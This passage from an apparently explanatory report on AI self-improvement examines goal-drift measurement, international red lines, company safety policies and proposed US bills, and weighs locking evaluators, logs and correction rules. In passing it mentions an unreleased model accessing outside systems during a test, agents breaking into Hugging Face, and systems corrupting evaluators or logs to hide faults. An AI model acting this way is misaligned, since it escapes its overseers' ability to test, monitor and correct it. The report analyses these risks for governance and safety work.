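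They argue that present safety methods mostly target a system's rewards, memory and current behaviour, and become unreliable if the system can freely change what it can represent, how it learns, or which edits it accepts. The paper supports this with a small artificial study but no evidence from systems in use. Its recommendation nonetheless fits the conclusion from Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents that a lock should cover the learning rule but not what the rule is supposed to update.

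### Measuring whether goals have changed

If designers do allow revisions, they need some way to tell whether a new version still has the old goals. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares a model's current answer with its first one:

index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in distribution + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

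The "distribution" part compares recent answers as a group with the early ones. Sahoo and colleagues derived the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 from a small set of trial tasks where people had judged whether the answers had drifted.

They tested the index on 189 tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. After each answer, the system scored it and wrote a prompt for a better one, for up to 20 rounds. It stopped early if the index passed the threshold, if progress stalled, or if the answer broke all its constraints.

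| Type of task (63 of each) | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average index | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the broken constraints involved fabrication. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that systems with such safeguards can improve while staying aligned, but the evidence is weak. They did not run the same tasks without the safeguards, so the safeguards may have made no difference. Stopping at the threshold also helped keep the averages below it. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many tasks settled on a stable answer, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

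A more basic problem is that the index measures changes in answers, and answers can change for reasons unrelated to goals. A program that becomes twice as long because it now handles errors will score as drift. Conversely, if the parcel robot's plan changes from "borrow the caretaker's key" to "steal the caretaker's key", most of the words and the whole structure stay the same. The formula for meaning gives 0.5 to unrelated answers and 1 to complete opposites. Even opposites would add only 0.38 to the index, so a change in meaning alone cannot trigger the alarm.

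Arike and colleagues' test of investment agents comes closer to measuring goals because it compares what the agents bought. Designers could test revisions similarly, by giving the old and new versions choices on which the intended goal and a likely substitute disagree. For example, a delivery to someone in a windowless office would distinguish a robot that seeks people from one that seeks windows. Such tests detect only the substitutes that someone has thought of. Designers must also assume that the first version had the right goal, a limitation that Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge for their own index.

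### Rules that name self-improvement

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless people explicitly approve the step and help carry it out. It followed a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that brings together Chinese and Western scientists. The signatories included the prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

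The statement extends to exact copies and to new systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers successors that a ban on changing one's "own" code would miss. It does not mention memory or the evaluator. An agent that gets better at its job by keeping notes has arguably improved itself, but few people would want a person to approve every note. The wording also doesn't specify how much a person has to do. AI systems already write much of the code that developers use to build new ones, and a manager who approved each step without reading it might satisfy the rule.

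IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to show their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross such lines. Safety engineers call such a structured argument a *safety case*. A developer who had to make a safety case before a training run would need to explain, for example, why the new model could not gain control of the software that trains it.

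Developers' own rules mostly take another approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with policies for keeping the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. Some set a threshold for automating AI research, beyond which the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards. The threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of which of its own parts it can edit, so it can cover Drexler's case of a locked model that builds better models for its developer. However, it restricts nothing until the model reaches it, and the company itself may decide whether it has.

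Where a company uses its models also matters, because automated AI research can take place before any public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages the risks covered by California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released. For models used internally, it applies only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

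After an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). None of these steps banned self-modification. Three weeks later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities.

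*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills to ban superintelligent AI in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another American bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. In a press release published by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar adds that the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". That provision would restrict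 an AI from building successors even if it never changed itself.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill, which Stan (2026) identifies in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* as the Human Control Over AI Act, deals with self-improvement most directly. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, it would ban AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input, at least until the government has set up safeguards. If the ban required both conditions, it would not cover a system that rewrote its scaffold but kept its objectives, which is how Omohundro expected a capable system to behave. The ban would also be hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody can read its objectives from its weights. The planned penalties for developers who disable kill switches, logging or containment are more concrete, since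 an inspector can check whether a log is running.

Both bills face strong opposition from the Republicans who control Congress. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, has said he hopes any safeguards will be voluntary.

### The case for and against a ban

A good argument for banning code modification is that tests remain informative only while the tested system stays the same. If an agent passes a safety test on Monday and rewrites its scaffold that night, the result may not apply on Tuesday. A ban also protects the parts that people rely on to discover other faults, such as logs, scores and the response to correction. It may not reduce performance much, because agents that edit themselves freely can damage themselves, as the Gödel Agent sometimes did.

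Opponents can answer that the ban targets the wrong thing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had fixed weights and could have done most of what they did under a strict ban on changing code. Legislators who believed a ban had solved the problem might neglect limits on network access and permissions, which would have been more relevant in that case. A broad ban would also stop useful work, such as an agent repairing a bug in its own tools or training a safer model.

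Narrow bans are easier to enforce than broad ones. An inspector can confirm that a program and its weights are unchanged by computing a short digital fingerprint of the files and comparing it with an earlier one. There is no equally simple way to show that a company's AI systems had no part in designing its next model. To check that, the inspector would need access to the company's training records and computing centres, and lawmakers would have to decide how much help from an AI system is too much.

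The objections are therefore much stronger against a general ban on self-improvement than against a lock on a few parts. The evaluator, the logs, the rule for accepting changes and the rule for learning from correction are good candidates for locking, because a system that corrupts them can hide its other faults or make them harder to repair. The system needs little ability to change these parts to do ordinary work, and its designers can still change them. The lock must also cover the information these parts depend on, such as the markers that the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector needed.
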